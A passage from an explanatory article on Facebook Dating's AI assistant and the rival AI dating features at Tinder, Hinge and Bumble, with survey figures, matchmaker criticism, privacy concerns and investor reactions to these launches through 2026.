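The 78 percent includes people who felt exhausted only "sometimes", so it doesn't mean that most users were close to quitting. The most common reason people gave for their exhaustion, at 40 percent, was that they couldn't find a good connection. A tool that replaces swiping with typed requests will help those people only if it finds them better matches.

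Young people seem to want help with dating but aren't very keen to get it from AI. YPulse's *Facebook is integrating AI into dating for finding users’ type* (2025) reports that a strong majority of 18-to-24-year-olds think dating is harder than it used to be, but only 22 percent are open to AI features in dating apps. DatingNews, however, writes that younger daters like Facebook Dating's AI features.

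Amber Lee, the matchmaker who doubted that young users would like AI-polished profiles, told Fortune (2025) that the new features "may feel like too little, too late". She said Gen Z already thinks of Facebook as a place for older people, so the launch looked to her "more like a PR stunt". She also said Gen Z had been slower than millennials to adopt AI in dating apps.

Neha Kumar, the product manager, gave the closest thing to a reply in the same article, pointing to the 10 percent rise in young adults' matches. She declined to say how many people used the service. Figures published weeks later support her case. The 1.77 million daily users amount to roughly one in 30 Americans aged 18 to 29, a group of about 53 million that includes people who are married or not looking.

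That answers Lee's point about Facebook's image better than her point about AI. The assistant only began rolling out in September, so it can't explain much of the audience Meta had by early November. A million people a day now use the assistant, which is stronger evidence of interest, but Meta doesn't give their ages.

### What Tinder, Hinge and Bumble do with AI

**Tinder.** Match Group has invested $20 million in AI, and Shibu lists Tinder's AI-powered matching, from February 2025, among the results. A more ambitious project is Chemistry, which Match Group described to investors in November 2025 while testing it in New Zealand and Australia. Chemistry asks users questions and, with their permission, analyzes the photos on their phone to learn about their interests and personality. The AI then chooses whom to suggest. Match Group's chief executive, Spencer Rascoff, said in February 2026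 that people could get one or two suggestions this way instead of swiping through many profiles.

Tinder's Chemistry has the same purpose as Facebook's new Instagram and interests steps, but it uses the phone's photo library, which is more private than an Instagram account. The library can include screenshots of bank statements or pictures of prescriptions. However, Tinder asks for access to the photos, while Meta already has years of data on its users' activity. Match Group's early descriptions of Chemistry included no figures on whether the photos lead to more dates.

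Tinder has also used AI to let users practice flirting. In the "Game Game", they flirt with a bot in scenes from an imaginary romantic comedy, but the bot doesn't affect whom they meet.

**Hinge.** Hinge introduced a new AI recommendation system in March 2025, and Match Group said it raised matches and exchanges of contact details by about 15 percent. This is the clearest result reported for any of the three apps, though the company hasn't published the test behind it. Exchanging phone numbers is a better sign than a like because people usually do it when they plan to meet.

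Since 2018, Hinge has also asked users who exchanged numbers whether they went on a date and whether they would like to see the person again. Facebook Dating does not collect this information, as far as Meta has disclosed. A model can learn from the answers which introductions led to dates and which of those went well, which is hard to tell from a conversation that simply stops after 200 messages. But answering is optional, and people who had a good date may be more willing to respond.

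Another Hinge tool, from January 2025, helps users edit what they have written on their profile. The recommendation system separately selects whom they see.

**Bumble** has gone furthest in giving up the swipe. In 2026 it announced an AI concierge that finds compatible matches and said it would remove swiping in some markets, according to Yahoo Finance's *Bumble's AI Dating Concierge Sparked a Reddit Sentiment Flip* (2026). According to Bumble's description that March, users tell the tool, called Bee, about their values, relationship goals and way of life in a private chat, and it looks for someone whose answers fit. Facebook's assistant would work similarly if Meta used both people's quiz answers and memories to pair them.

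The Yahoo Finance headline refers to a score for Reddit opinion of Bumble, which rose from 29 to 76. The rise shows that people wrote more favorably about Bumble, but it doesn't show whether their dates improved. Over the year before the article, Bumble's paying users had fallen 20.5 percent to 3.3 million.

Bumble also has two less ambitious AI tools. One suggests opening messages, and the other, Deception Detector, looks for fake, spam and scam profiles. Deception Detector may help users more than a better matching system would, because even a perfect match is useless if the profile is fake.

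Match Group is also backing Overtone, a separate dating service planned from the start around using AI and voice tools to introduce people. Justin McLeod, Hinge's founder, stepped down as Hinge's chief executive to run it. Match Group said McLeod's team had developed the idea inside Hinge during 2025. The company also said it would lead Overtone's first funding round in early 2026 and keep a substantial stake. Meta's upcoming voice conversations will therefore compete with an idea Hinge was already working on when Meta launched its assistant.

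### How investors and rivals responded

Investors reacted most strongly to Facebook Dating before it launched. When Zuckerberg announced it in May 2018, Match Group's shares fell about 20 percent at one point, according to Segarra (2018). TipRanks reported that shares in Match Group and Bumble also fell after Meta announced the assistant and Meet Cute in September 2025.

No comparable fall has been linked to the December 2026 update, and neither company has publicly responded to it. Bumble's share price would be a poor guide to the update's effect. In October, Bumble agreed to a cash buyout by Ithaca Holdings at $6.05 a share, and its stock jumped 56 percent (Moadel, 2026, *Bumble Soars 56% as Ithaca Holdings Agrees to Take It Private*). Investors who expect a fixed price care much less about a competitor's news than about whether the deal will go through.

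The press response was mild. KBY Technologies called the Instagram step "a sensible change for most people" but was warier of the assistant's memory, which gives a company a growing record of what someone wants in a partner. It also quoted Digital Trends, which wrote that the suggested interests raise questions about how much personal information people want to bring into dating.

Facebook Dating's rivals were struggling well before the December update. Bumble's revenue fell 10 percent in 2025 to $966 million, while Match Group's was flat (Fortune, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Match Group's revenue fell 1.2 percent to $853.1 million and it lost paying users, according to StockStory's *MTCH Q2 Deep Dive* (2026). Match Group's paying users fell again in the third quarter, and Bumble missed analysts' sales expectations that quarter.

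The figures don't show that a free competitor is taking the rival apps' customers. People may be leaving because they are tired of dating apps or can no longer afford them. Bumble's experiments suggest that it takes the possibility of fatigue seriously. In June 2026 it began a New York test of Plans, a feature that lets users pay to join small in-person gatherings (StockStory, 2026, *Bumble (BMBL) Stock Trades Up, Here Is Why*). Bumble earns money from Plans when people meet, rather than when they keep searching.

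Facebook Dating launched in stages, from Colombia in 2018 to Europe in 2020, which allows a better test of whether it takes paying customers from other apps. If it does, those apps' numbers should have weakened in each place soon after it launched there, compared with places that didn't have it yet. The pandemic would complicate the European comparison, and the apps would have to release figures by country. Match Group's third-quarter results came out on November 2, a month before Meta's update, so they can't show any effect from it.
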